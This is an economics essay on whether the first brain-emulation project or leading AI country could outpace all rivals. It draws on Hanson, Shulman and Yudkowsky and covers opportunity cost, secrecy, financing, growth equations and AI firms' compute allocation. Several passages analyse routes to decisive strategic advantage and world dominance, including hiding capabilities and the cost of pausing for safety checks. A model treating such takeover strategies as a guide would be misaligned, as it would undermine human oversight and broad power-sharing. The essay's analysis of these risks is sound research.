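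### What keeps competitors close

On 16 November, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how much more performance the best product offers for its cost than competing products do. He used lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples when he introduced the list, but most of the factors also apply to emulations.

- With more competitors, the best beats the second best by less, although it beats the average by more. Dozens of projects should make for a closer race than two or three, provided that enough of them survive.
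- Unequal resources lead to unequal results. Billion-dollar projects may start out fairly level, but not if a government takes one over and gives it the national server farms.
- Competitors drift further apart when they work longer before anyone compares their products. A project that keeps its emulations in-house for years, as UberTool planned to, could emerge with a bigger lead than one that sells early.
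- Results vary more when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Hanson thought most of the savings on emulations would come from small improvements. A final breakthrough in modelling brain cells would have the opposite effect.
- When firms buy from each other, a winner's gains are partly its suppliers' gains. A leader that wants millions more processors will push up their price, and the chip makers can spend the money on better chips that they also sell to its rivals.
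- Leaked information narrows the gap, especially when competitors share standards and design features. All these projects would be copying human brains, though they might use different scanners and file formats.
- If buyers care a great deal about small differences in quality, a slightly better product can take most of the market. Shulman's story of the Alices and Bob works this way. But several firms can survive if each suits a different niche, for example if one has the best emulated surgeon and another has the best programmer.
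- Someone who can seize and defend a resource for much less than it is worth gains a further advantage by getting there first. Shulman imagined the leader buying up much of the world's existing hardware, which would be far cheaper before the sellers knew why it wanted the machines.
- Early wins lead to bigger differences if they help a competitor win again.

Yudkowsky put most weight on the last of these factors, along with recursivity. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Hanson didn't weight the factors, so we can't tell from his list whether a strong cumulative advantage would outweigh the effects of many competitors and shared suppliers.

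Hanson relied on history for a rough answer. The ancestors of present-day life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, whereas the first farmers and the first industrialists shared their gains much more widely. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it "seems to bode well for our future". This trend toward wider sharing rests on very few cases, and he later predicted that emulations would break it.

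### What Hanson kept and changed

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the same trend in more detail. When humans replaced their near relatives, all but one subspecies died out. Many foragers were able to take up farming, and the gains from English industry spread to nearby Europe and, less so, to the rest of the world. Hanson attributed this trend to latecomers becoming better at copying and the world economy becoming more specialised. But he expected the gains from emulations to be shared less equally than those from farming or industry. He thought most emulations would be copies of about a thousand people, and that most ordinary humans would probably be better off materially but have much less influence.

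Accepting this doesn't mean accepting Shulman's main point, because the inequality is between people who are widely copied and people who aren't. That inequality could arise even if the first project didn't stay ahead of its rivals, because many competing firms could employ copies of the same thousand people.

Hanson later moved closer to Shulman on whether copies would cooperate. In the 2008 comments, Shulman had said copying one mind was an easy way to build a cartel of unprecedented size and cohesion. Hanson replied, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He doubted that early emulations would cooperate well enough to support strong cartels. In the book, copies of the same person form clans that their members trust more than any other group. The clans are legally liable for what their members do and can hold large stakes in the firms where they work. Hanson still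 expected strong competition between emulations and did not predict a cartel that would rule the world. But a project staffed from one such clan might keep its secrets better than his remark about twins implies.

Hanson still expected the economy to double roughly every month, more from growth in the number of emulations than from innovation. A rival with slightly worse methods but more hardware might then keep up with the leader by making more copies. Foresight Institute's *What If Cheap Emulations* (2023), a summary of a talk by Hanson, gives his estimate that the transition would take less than a decade.

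Baum (2017) notes in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review of Hanson's book, that only parts of two chapters cover the creation of the emulation world. Most of the book describes how that world works once it exists, which tells us little about who would win in the first year. Hanson did recommend subsidies to make the transition smoother, more equal and more transparent. In 2008 he had similarly advised people who feared a single dominant winner to promote the conditions that keep competitors close.

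Hanson's most useful later argument against Shulman is that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. He was replying to people who thought emulated researchers would invent ordinary AI almost at once. Hanson said that where people have measured the relationship, research progress seems to rise with something like the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make about twice as much progress. He also argued that a million emulations running at a million times human speed cost as much as a trillion running at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

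On that rule, the leader who gets five times as many hours for a billion dollars would advance only 2.2 times as fast as its rival. The rule also changes Shulman's growth equation. If the square root applies to the knowledge that researchers add each year, then

ds/dt = √(h·e(s))

With e = c·s^a, knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to s^(a/2), so growth is explosive only if a is above 2, rather than above 1 as in the original equation. If a is 1, each doubling of efficiency now takes longer than the last, instead of the same time.

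Hanson supported his view by comparing countries. He argued that if innovation rose in proportion to the number of researchers, countries that spent more on research should grow much faster, and they don't clearly do so. This evidence is weaker if discoveries leak, as Hanson himself believed, because a country can grow by using what other countries discover. Its growth might have little to do with its own research budget, even if research was very productive for the world as a whole.

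Even if progress grows only with the square root of staff size, a well-equipped leader has a considerable advantage. If the project of 3,000 people acquires three million emulated researchers, its staff grows about a thousandfold and its progress speeds up about 32-fold. During a one-year lead, it would do work that would have taken the original staff about 32 years.

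## What opportunity cost implies for using emulations in one's own research

In that last calculation, the leader puts all three million emulations to work on research. It could have rented them to customers instead, and Hanson thought Shulman and Yudkowsky were not counting the lost rent. The three argued about this in the comments below Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, and Miller joined in near the end.

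### Wholesale and retail

Hanson claimed that anyone with wealth can invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that this overlooked the use of emulated researchers to make cheaper emulations: "Whoever has the cheapest ems to start with gets the cheapest research done." Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, but Yudkowsky replied that he still didn't see the connection. He accepted that the leader's emulations weren't free, but meant that it paid wholesale prices for them while everyone else paid retail.

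Hanson explained that the opportunity cost of a product is the revenue its owner could get by selling or renting it to others, whatever it cost to make. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20 an hour to run and customers will pay $50 an hour for her work. Yudkowsky would count an hour of her research as costing her owner $20, but Hanson would count it as $50, because the owner gives up $50 by not renting her out. A rival that hires her for its own research also pays $50. The owner makes $30 on every hour, so it gets richer, but it can't do research any more cheaply than its customers can.

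Hanson also argued from how firms behave. If buying wholesale from yourself were a big competitive advantage, he said, firms would want to join large cooperatives and buy wholesale from one another. In fact, conglomerates tend to suffer from clumsy internal pricing, and they usually work better broken up unless they have some other large saving from doing several things at once.

Shulman's answer to Hanson is that only the leader would know how to build a cost-effective emulation. But if rivals can rent the same emulated engineers for close to what they cost to run, they get nearly the same return on their research spending without knowing the method. So Shulman's argument also depends on what a rival would pay for an hour of emulated research and what the leader gives up by using that hour itself.

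Nobody in the thread worked out what opportunity cost implies for using emulations in one's own research. Hanson complained that he couldn't win a war of attrition against Shulman, whose replies were always several times longer than Hanson's comments, and challenged him to briefly summarize his main argument.

### What an hour costs its owner

Accountants face a version of the same problem. When one division of a firm makes engines and another puts them into cars, the firm has to decide what the engine division should charge. Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956) gave what became the textbook answer, which Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarises as the market price or, failing that, the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). Baldenius's *Internal Pricing* (2009) adds that if the firm could also sell the product outside, marginal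 cost has to include the opportunity cost of not selling it. That opportunity cost depends on how much competition the firm faces and whether it has spare capacity.

Hanson is right about a project that has all its hardware busy and is one of many sellers, with sales too small to affect the price. If the going rate for an emulation's work is $50 an hour, each hour the project uses one for its own research costs it $50 in lost sales. According to Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006), almost all of the literature agrees that firms should price internal sales at the market price when the outside market is competitive.

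But the leader in Shulman's story is the only seller. Suppose the demand for emulated labour is

P = 100 − Q

where P is the price of an hour in dollars and Q is the number of hours sold each day, in thousands. Nobody pays more than $100, perhaps because a human engineer will do the work for that. An emulation costs $10 an hour to run, and the leader can rent as much hardware as it likes at that rate. Its revenue is 100Q − Q², so each additional hour brings in 100 − 2Q. The leader should keep selling until that figure falls to the running cost of $10. It therefore sells 45,000 hours a day at $55 each and makes a daily profit of $2.025 million.

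Now suppose the leader's research team asks for another thousand hours. Selling those hours instead would bring in $54,000, but the leader would have to cut its price by $1 for everyone and so lose $45,000 on the hours it was already selling. The remaining $9,000 is less than the $10,000 it costs to run the hours, so using them for research costs the leader only the $10 an hour it spends running them. A rival laboratory pays $55 an hour. Yudkowsky is therefore right in this case, because the leader gets 5.5 times as much research labour for the same money.

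Hanson's definition of opportunity cost gives the same answer if "revenue" means the change in the leader's total revenue. It gives the wrong answer only if we take the forgone revenue to be the price customers pay. The two are equal for a wheat farmer but can differ greatly for a monopolist. Hanson himself expected exclusive rights to cheap emulations to be worth many trillions of dollars, which would hardly be possible unless the price was well above the cost.

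The gap is smaller when hardware is scarce. Suppose the leader can run only 30,000 emulation hours a day and sells them all at $70 each. If it moves some of them to research, it loses $70 on each but can charge its remaining customers slightly more, so the net loss is about $40 an hour. The rival pays $70, so the leader gets about 1.75 times as many research hours per dollar.

Baldenius's general formula for the right internal price is P(1 − 1/ε), where P is the price outside customers pay and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. At $70 the elasticity is about 2.3, which gives an internal price of $40. Elasticity is higher when other sellers offer close substitutes, because customers leave more readily. With an elasticity of 10, the leader's discount on its own emulations is only 10%.

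| Leader's position | A rival pays per hour | An hour costs the leader | Leader's hours for each hour the rival can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of many sellers, hardware full | $50 | $50 | 1 |
| Only seller, hardware to spare | $55 | $10 | 5.5 |
| Only seller, hardware full | $70 | $40 | 1.75 |
| Anyone can run emulations for $10 | $10 | $10 | 1 |

A leader whose hardware is fully used also loses its discount as it moves more emulations into research. If it uses 20,000 of the 30,000 hours for research, the price to customers rises to $90 and another research hour costs the leader about $80. When it uses nearly all of them, another research hour costs about $100, as much as a human engineer. The leader would therefore put its whole workforce on research only if it had plenty of idle hardware or the research was worth the full price.

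The leader might be able to charge each customer a different price. If it had spare hardware, it would keep adding customers until the next one would pay only $10, so an hour of research would still cost it $10. It could charge a rival laboratory as much as the laboratory would pay. If all its hardware were in use, the leader would have to give up its least valuable sale for each hour of research, which is $70 in this example. Hanson would then be right about the leader's cost, but the rival could be paying $90 or more.

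So Hanson and Yudkowsky could each be right at different times. If the method arrives when many computers are idle, the second row of the table applies to the leader at first. The third row applies as the leader fills those computers, and the fourth applies to everyone once rivals have equally good methods. The leader's research is cheap only until the idle computers are full, so how much it gets done at that low cost depends on how soon they fill up.

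### Why firms don't all form cooperatives

If a supplier charges well above its costs, its customers do have a reason to merge with it. Suppose the leader rents emulated hours to a software studio that is the only seller of some product. Each copy takes an hour of work and has no other cost, and demand is again P = 100 − Q. The leader's most profitable price is $55 an hour. The studio adds its own markup and sells 22,500 copies a day at $77.50. Together they earn about $1.52 million a day. If one firm owned both businesses, it would cut the product's price to $55, sell 45,000 copies a day and earn $2.025 million, a third more. Economists call adding one markup on top of another double marginalisation.

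Firms do respond to such markups, often by making the input themselves. Baldenius says buying specialised inputs from outsiders can mean paying monopoly prices or giving away proprietary technology. But most of what a firm buys comes from suppliers with plenty of competitors. A baker who joined a cooperative with a flour mill wouldn't save much, because competition already keeps the mill's prices close to its costs.

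A larger organisation also has drawbacks. In the models that Baldenius describes, the selling division exaggerates its costs and managers waste effort haggling. They also put off useful investments because another division will capture part of the benefit through bargaining. Headquarters typically doesn't know enough to set the right price itself. This supports Hanson's point about conglomerates. An emulation project could easily make the same mistakes. If it charged its laboratory the full market price of $55 an hour, the laboratory would turn down work worth $40 an hour that cost only $10 an hour to do.

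Large cooperatives are rare, which is good evidence that most firms would gain little by buying from themselves. This is much weaker evidence about a firm that is the only source of cheap engineers, because ordinary firms are rarely in that position.

The comparison is also flawed because members of a cooperative are glad to supply each other, while the leader would be supplying a laboratory that wants to put it out of business. If the rival develops an equally cheap emulation, and each firm decides how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given, each will sell 30,000 hours a day at $40. The leader's profit will fall from $2.025 million a day to $900,000. If they compete on price instead, both may end up charging $10 and making no profit. The leader might therefore reasonably refuse to sell research hours to the rival at $55, or at any price the rival could afford. The rival would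 then have to hire humans at $100 an hour or find another company to rent the emulations on its behalf.

### When the leader sells nothing

A leader might withhold its emulations from all customers, including those who aren't rivals. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains part of the reason. Without special legal protection, the owner of valuable information can't just sell it on the open market, because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and become a competitor. It's also hard to agree on a price, since buyers don't know what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow concluded that without such protection, the original owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it.

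He didn't think this was a very good monopoly. The owner may be worse than others at exploiting what it knows. A team of neuroscientists, for example, might have no idea how to run a law firm. Using information productively also tends to reveal some of it, and staff take more with them when they change jobs.

Arrow's argument is strongest against selling the method. Renting out emulated engineers by the hour is safer, because the customer gets an engineer's work without getting a copy of the engineer. But it still reveals that somebody has cheap emulations, which could prompt the government takeover that Shulman expected.

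Suppose the leader in the earlier example believes that any sale would reveal that it has emulations. Because a single sale might end its monopoly, it sells no hours, and an additional hour of research costs only the $10 it takes to run. The leader still gives up $2.025 million a day in profit by not selling, but that loss is the same however many hours it uses for research.

If the laboratory uses 45,000 hours a day, the lost profit is $45 an hour. Adding the running cost gives $55, exactly what a rival would have paid if the leader had been willing to sell. If the laboratory uses 450,000 hours a day, the lost profit is only $4.50 an hour and the full cost is $14.50. Secrecy therefore costs less per hour when the laboratory is larger. This helps Shulman's side, because he imagined a huge laboratory, but only if the leader can find ten times as much hardware without driving up its rent or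 attracting attention.

Whether hiding pays also depends on how much selling would raise the risk of losing the secret. Hiding forgoes about $739 million a year in sales. Suppose keeping the method exclusive is worth $10 billion, including Shulman's gain from delaying sales until costs have fallen. If selling would raise the chance of losing exclusivity that year by ten percentage points, the expected loss is $1 billion, more than the forgone sales, so the leader should stay hidden. At five percentage points the expected loss is $500 million, and it should sell. A leader can also stay hidden while quietly selling some of its emulations' work, such as computer games. An hour of research then costs whatever another hour of game-writing would have earned.

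The leader may use few research hours even if they are cheap. Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an improvement than an outside inventor would gain by licensing it to a competitive industry, because the improvement partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. In the running example, suppose research could cut the cost of an emulation from $10 an hour to $4. The monopolist's profit would rise from $2.025 million a day to $2.304 million, a gain of $279,000. An inventor who licensed the same improvement to a competitive industry could collect $540,000 a day by charging a royalty of $6 an hour on 90,000 hours.

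Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent anything and enter the monopolist's market. If a rival is a year behind, the leader's existing profits give it a reason to do more research, because it could lose most of them if the rival got ahead. A leader that felt completely safe might sell more and research less, which would make it easier to catch.

### Could a rival borrow enough to keep up?

Miller considered a case in which firm A has a cost-effective emulation and firm B doesn't, and B would need a lot of time and capital to develop one. He agreed that A could get more revenue out of a dollar than B could. But he said that if lenders expect B to make an economic profit in the long run, B can raise all the money it wants. So A has no advantage in the financial markets, even if its accounts always look better.

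Economic profit is revenue minus both ordinary expenses and opportunity costs. In Miller's example, someone has to choose between doing X for $20 and doing Y for $22. An accountant would say the profit from Y is $22, while an economist would say it is $2.

B can borrow, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks the leader wins because its rivals run out of cash. But A can borrow too. If both firms borrow until another dollar of research is no longer worth it, A will do more research than B because it pays less for each hour. B can match A's hours only by spending several times as much for as long as the cost difference lasts.

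Investors would pay for that only if success were likely enough. Suppose it takes 50 million hours of research to get from B's present design to a cheap emulation. With A's emulated engineers at $20 an hour and B's human ones at $100, as before, the work costs A $1 billion and B $5 billion. If success would be worth $12 billion to either firm, investors break even at about an 8% chance of success for A and 42% for B. If each had a 30% chance, investors would fund A and turn B down. B would then be short of money for the reason Shulman gave, even though the capital market is working perfectly.

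B can probably also expect to earn less than A did. A lender who expects B to succeed should also expect it to compete with A. In the earlier example, a second seller earns at best $900,000 a day, less than half of what the monopolist earned, and may earn nothing if the two compete on price. Miller's argument requires B to make an economic profit, and strong competition could eliminate that profit just as B catches up. A government afraid of being left behind wouldn't care about the lost profit, and Miller expected governments to spend trillions on emulations.

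Even with enough money, B would still have to hire engineers. Fifty million hours is a year's work for about 25,000 people. B would have to find that many who could do the job, presumably by bidding them away from other laboratories, and train them all, whereas A can copy the engineers it has. If B takes three years to hire its staff and do the work, even a generous loan won't recover that time.

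Arrow argued that even ordinary research is hard to fund with outside money. Investors can't easily tell whether a project failed through bad luck or bad decisions. If they take on all the risk, the people running the project have less reason to make it succeed, just as a fully insured owner has less reason to prevent fires. Arrow concluded that economies tend to spend too little on risky research, and noted that firms mostly relied on their own funds rather than outside equity. His partial solution was a large corporation, which can insure itself by running many small projects. On this view, B has a better chance as a division of a rich company than as an independent firm.

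B also has to persuade its backers that its approach will work. They may have to take this on trust, because describing the approach in detail could give away something valuable. Persuading them might be easier for B than for the first emulation projects if people know that A has already made cheap emulations.

Shulman's replies to Miller, about unenforceable debts and government seizure, seem to apply more to A than to B. B has no cheap emulation to seize, and it can say openly that it wants to build one. A has to choose between keeping its secret and raising large sums from strangers, so B might find it easier to borrow for a while, even though its technology is worse.

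B's lenders should still worry about A. If they think that soon no court may be able to constrain A, they may doubt that B's debts, or anyone's, will be worth much. They would be reluctant to finance B if they expected Shulman's scenario, and much more willing if they expected Hanson's. Miller's argument therefore can't settle the disagreement between Shulman and Hanson, because it is strongest in a world already fairly close to Hanson's.

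### How AI developers divide their computing power

AI developers face a similar choice. They can use a chip to train new models and run experiments, or to serve paying customers.

In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1 billion on computing for research and $1.8 billion on running its models for users, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research group. Its own research and development therefore took very roughly 70% of the total. (The share is approximate because OpenAI was spreading the $1 billion over several years.) Epoch AI reported in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the split was about even by 2025. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled over that period, so its researchers still had nearly three times as much as in 2024.

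Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems instead to have used most of its computing for its own work. It published its accounts in an October 2026 prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Using those accounts, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Serving paying customers took at most 27% in the later period.

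The accounts also roughly show the difference between wholesale and retail prices. In the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion for services that cost it $2.4 billion to run. The retail price was therefore nearly seven times the running cost, a bigger gap than in the second row of the table. If Anthropic had spare hardware, Yudkowsky's argument would apply almost exactly, because its own researchers could use Claude for about a seventh of what an outside laboratory would pay.

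But Anthropic didn't have hardware to spare. It said that customers had consistently wanted more computing power than it had available. A chip kept for research could have been earning money, so the running cost understates the opportunity cost. If the $5.9 billion of computing that went to training, research and internal use had earned money at the same rate as the rest, it would have brought in about $41 billion. That figure is certainly too high, because Anthropic would have had to cut its prices to sell so much more, and without research it would have had no models to sell. The true opportunity cost is somewhere between the running cost and that figure.

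Anthropic also rents extra computing power at short notice, at a higher price, when demand exceeds its supply. As long as it can do that, using a chip for an hour of research can't cost it more than an hour's rent on a replacement. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, so Anthropic still has a good deal to bid for.

Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.14 a year earlier. Keeping chips from customers had become much more expensive, but Anthropic still increased the share it kept. This may be partly because it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but it runs all its computing as one shared pool and could have moved more of it to customers. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean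 that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is close to Shulman's reason for keeping emulations in the laboratory. OpenAI has moved towards serving customers, so other developers will not necessarily make the same choice as Anthropic.

Anthropic's history also supports Miller's claim about borrowing. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021, so it started out behind OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that it lost $8.06 billion on its operations in 2025, on revenue of $4.59 billion. Yet Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the share sale could bring in as much as $100 billion more. Investors were clearly willing to fund years of losses when they liked the prospects.

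Amazon and Google are unusual among those investors, though, because they also sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, so part of their investment comes back to them as sales. Anthropic also didn't have to do its research at five times OpenAI's cost. Both companies rented most of their hardware from cloud providers, and Anthropic could expect the courts to enforce its contracts. Its success shows that a rival with comparable costs can raise enormous sums, but the rival in Shulman's scenario is much worse off.

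SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five leading developers that Epoch AI compared at the end of 2025, yet it now rents some of its capacity to other developers. Tom's Hardware puts its deal with Anthropic at up to $120.5 billion, running into 2029. SpaceXAI could have kept those chips for its own research, but it evidently decided that the rent was worth more, which is how Hanson said an owner should think about opportunity cost. However, Anthropic already had about twice as much computing power as SpaceXAI, so in this case the sensible decision gave more hardware to the company that was ahead.

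## When reinvestment widens, preserves or closes a gap

Once a leader's rivals have their own emulations, they can also use them for research. If everyone reinvests everything, the gap may widen, stay the same or close, depending mainly on whether a group's growth speeds up or slows down as the group gets bigger.

### What a year's lead is worth

Suppose two groups start with the same wealth and each doubles it every D years, but one starts L years before the other. By the time the second group starts, the first has doubled its wealth L/D times, so it is 2^(L/D) times as rich. That ratio stays constant as long as both grow at the same rate.

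| Doubling time | Wealth ratio after a one-month lead | Wealth ratio after a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.004 | 1.05 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 4,096 |
| 1 week | 20 | several quadrillion |

Hanson's own figures point to the bottom two rows. He thought a lead could hardly be much more than a year, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) he suggested that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, might soon double every week to every month. He based this on history. Farming had sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, so he expected the next jump to be of a similar size. (Dividing 15 years by those two numbers actually gives about three weeks to three months. A year's lead would then be worth somewhere between 16-fold and 100,000-fold.)

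Hanson didn't conclude that the leader would end up thousands of times richer than everyone else, because he expected other people's wealth to grow too. The formula, though, assumes that the second group's wealth doesn't grow until its own start date. In his account, the wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build and supply the machines, grows about as fast as the economy. They don't need their own emulations because they sell things to the people who have them.

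Suppose the leader starts with 1% of the world's wealth and doubles it every month for a year. The leader ends the year with 98% of the total if everyone else's wealth stays the same, but still has 1% if everyone else's wealth also doubles every month. The ratio in the table therefore applies only to a leader that grows separately from the world economy, either by producing most of what it needs or by buying it from people who gain little from the sale.

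The one-year lead and the monthly doubling may also occur at different times. Hanson's lead is the gap between the first working emulation and the second. On his slower timetable, modelled on the Industrial Revolution, the economy takes about three years from the first noticeable change to reach annual doubling, and a one-year lead then amounts to a factor of two. Growth then speeds up, with perhaps a millionfold increase over the next two years, but by then the other projects have had several years to catch up.

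Growth at that pace might not last long either. Hanson counts nine doublings of the economy under hunting and gathering, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. An era of ten monthly doublings would last ten months, so a rival a year behind would miss all of it. In his 2008 post, he thought a few years of rapid growth might lead to even faster growth or to ultimate limits.

### Two projects a year apart

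Steady doubling is only one possibility. If we choose units so that the constants drop out, Shulman's growth equation becomes

ds/dt = s^a

where s is accumulated research and a is the returns to research, as before. Each project begins with s = 1, and one begins a time unit before the other. The unit is the time that the first emulated staff would take to match all the research done so far, which was one year in the earlier example with 30,000 emulated researchers. The table gives the leader's accumulated research as a multiple of the follower's.

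| Returns to research | When the follower starts | Half a year later | 0.9 years later | 18 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| a = 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| a = 1.5 | 4 | 9 | 121 | no finite answer |

In all three cases, the follower reaches each level of knowledge exactly one year after the leader. The cases differ in how much the leader gains during that year. With a = 0.5, each year adds a smaller percentage to the leader's knowledge than the year before. With a = 1.5, each year adds a larger percentage, and the leader's knowledge becomes infinite one year after the follower starts, when the follower's has only quadrupled.

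Emulation efficiency is proportional to s^a, so the gap in efficiency differs from the gap in research. With a = 0.5, the leader's emulations are 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's at first and 1.05 times as efficient after 18 years. With a = 1.5, they go from 8 times as efficient to 1,331 times as efficient in less than eleven months.

Dividing the equation by s gives a proportional growth rate of s^(a − 1). If that rate rises with s, the project with more accumulated research grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio between the projects widens. If the rate is constant, the ratio stays the same, and if it falls, the ratio narrows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for a single AI developer: with outside inputs such as human staff held fixed, growth accelerates if a 1% rise in the stock of technology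 raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%. The same rule applies to a race because the leader is a project further along the same curve.

The rule can apply even if nobody improves a mind. Yudkowsky noted in November 2008 that progress can accelerate under constant effort if each piece of knowledge creates more opportunities for the next. He expected the effect to be much stronger when the knowledge also improved the researchers.

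The leader's advantage can be large at first even if the efficiency ratio shrinks over time. If both projects have hardware for three million researchers instead of 30,000, a year's lead is a hundred time units. With a = 0.5, the leader's emulations are 51 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, and twice as efficient a year later. A leader that meant to use its lead quickly would care much more about the 51-fold advantage than the twofold one.

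The follower can also make up for lost time with more hardware. With a = 0.5, a follower with twice the leader's hardware catches up in research after one year. With a = 1, twice the hardware lets it catch up after a year and then pull ahead. With a = 1.5, twice the hardware only keeps the ratio at 4, so the follower needs more than that to close the gap. If the leader bought up the world's computers early, as Shulman suggests, it would speed up its own research and keep the follower from catching up this way.

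If returns diminish, a permanent hardware advantage still leads to a permanent research advantage. With a = 0.5, a project that always has twice its rival's hardware ends up with about four times the accumulated research, whichever started first. Its lead comes from having more machines, so it lasts only if the rival can't buy as many.

### The cost of spending the returns

So far both projects have reinvested everything. Hanson accused Shulman of assuming that groups would feel compelled to do this because they expected to fight. Shulman's commercial case for delaying sales didn't depend on that assumption.

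Suppose one group reinvests all its returns, while an equally rich rival reinvests 90% and spends the rest on its owners' comfort, on weapons, or on safety tests that don't make its emulations cheaper. With steady growth, the first group's wealth doubles ten times in the time the rival's doubles nine times, so the first group becomes twice as rich as the rival. After ten more doublings, it is four times as rich. At today's pace of one doubling every 15 years, the first group would take 150 years to become twice as rich as its rival. At one doubling a month, it would take ten months.

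A group that spends a tenth of its returns loses about 0.04% of its relative wealth each month if wealth doubles every 15 years, and almost 7% if it doubles every month. A project that halts for a month to check that its emulations are still sane loses 0.4% of its relative wealth at the slower rate and half at the faster one. A careful leader could reasonably accept the smaller loss but worry about the larger one.

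The result is less alarming if we measure the lead in time. Suppose a leader has a one-year head start and begins spending a tenth of its returns when a rival enters, while the rival reinvests everything. The rival catches up after ten years, whether wealth doubles every month or every 15 years. Faster growth lets the rival gain ground more quickly, but it also makes the leader's initial lead in wealth larger. If the leader spends half its returns, the rival catches up after two years.

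By contrast, a leader that is twice as rich as its rival, but spends a tenth of its returns instead of reinvesting them, keeps its lead for only ten months at monthly doubling. This case seems more relevant to a rich government that enters the race late, because it can have a lot of money without a head start.

When research has diminishing returns, spending matters less. With a = 0.5, a project that puts 90% as much effort into research as its rival eventually falls 19% behind in accumulated research, but never further. With a = 1.5, the gap grows much larger. If both start together, the full-effort project's accumulated research becomes infinite when the other project's has grown only 100-fold.

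Very fast growth also gives everyone a reason to save. If wealth doubles every month, spending a million dollars today means having about $4 billion less in a year. Hanson expected interest rates to be about as high as growth rates, so even people who owned no emulations would face this choice. Large differences in saving would then need a special cause, such as voters who wanted their share immediately. Rivals may also spend on arms because they expect each other to, which would leave both with less wealth but might not change their relative wealth.

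### Shared investment, land and energy

The calculations above treat each group's wealth as separate, but investors often own parts of several competing firms. If outsiders own 30% of the leader's shares, their holding doubles whenever the leader's value doubles, so they still have three dollars in the firm for every seven the insiders have. A leader could avoid this by refusing outside money, but it would have to do without whatever that money would have bought.

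In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson had already listed a related condition for very rapid growth: "investment externalities must remain within certain limits". An externality is an effect of an investment on people other than the investor. If most of the benefit of better emulations goes to firms that didn't pay for the research, each firm has less reason to pay for it. The economy may then grow more slowly than the technology would allow, and the leader extends its lead by less.

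Land and energy have a similar effect when other people own them. Hanson imagined billions of tiny robots with emulated minds living in the volume of one skyscraper and paying astronomical rents. Suppose rent and electricity take 20% of everything the emulations produce. The income of the land and energy owners then doubles whenever output doubles, so the leader can't outgrow them unless it buys them out. Buying them out is cheapest before they foresee this growth, but that is also when the leader has the least money.

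Physical supplies would eventually slow everyone down. Doubling every month for two years multiplies output about 17 million times. Power stations probably couldn't keep up with that, even if each emulation used far less electricity than the first ones. When a project runs short of energy, much of its researchers' work will go into getting more output from the same supply. If the easy savings come first, as Hanson expected, the follower will still have easy ones to make when the leader has only hard ones left.

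### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies the same growth logic to countries. It asks whether the country that leads in AI could, without attacking anyone, gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The essay assumes AI that can do both mental and physical work, so a country can spend its output on making more AI workers, which produce more output. It calls its conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

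Its illustration uses the equation dY/dt = kY², where Y is a country's output and k is a constant. This is the a = 2 case, so the larger country's lead always widens. If one country starts twice as large as another, its output becomes infinite by the time the smaller one's has doubled. No real economy's output would become infinite, but the larger country could reach 99% of world output long before the equation stopped applying.

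The first difficulty is that countries that trade freely grow as a unit, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world by itself. Forethought thinks this is plausible because Britain's share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's gives roughly that figure.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

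Even a country with more than half of world output can't make everything itself, and no country could produce advanced chips alone without a painful loss of output at first. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, and it would regain its earlier output after about 1.6 doublings. This would take about 19 months if output doubles every year, or 11 days if it doubles every week. The leader's threat to end trade might be enough to win a deal that let it keep trading and still pull ahead.

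This answers part of Hanson's autarky argument, but only for a country that is already dominant and growing fast. An emulation project with 1% of world output would suffer far more than its suppliers if trade between them stopped. It would also have to survive the months before its growth became fast.

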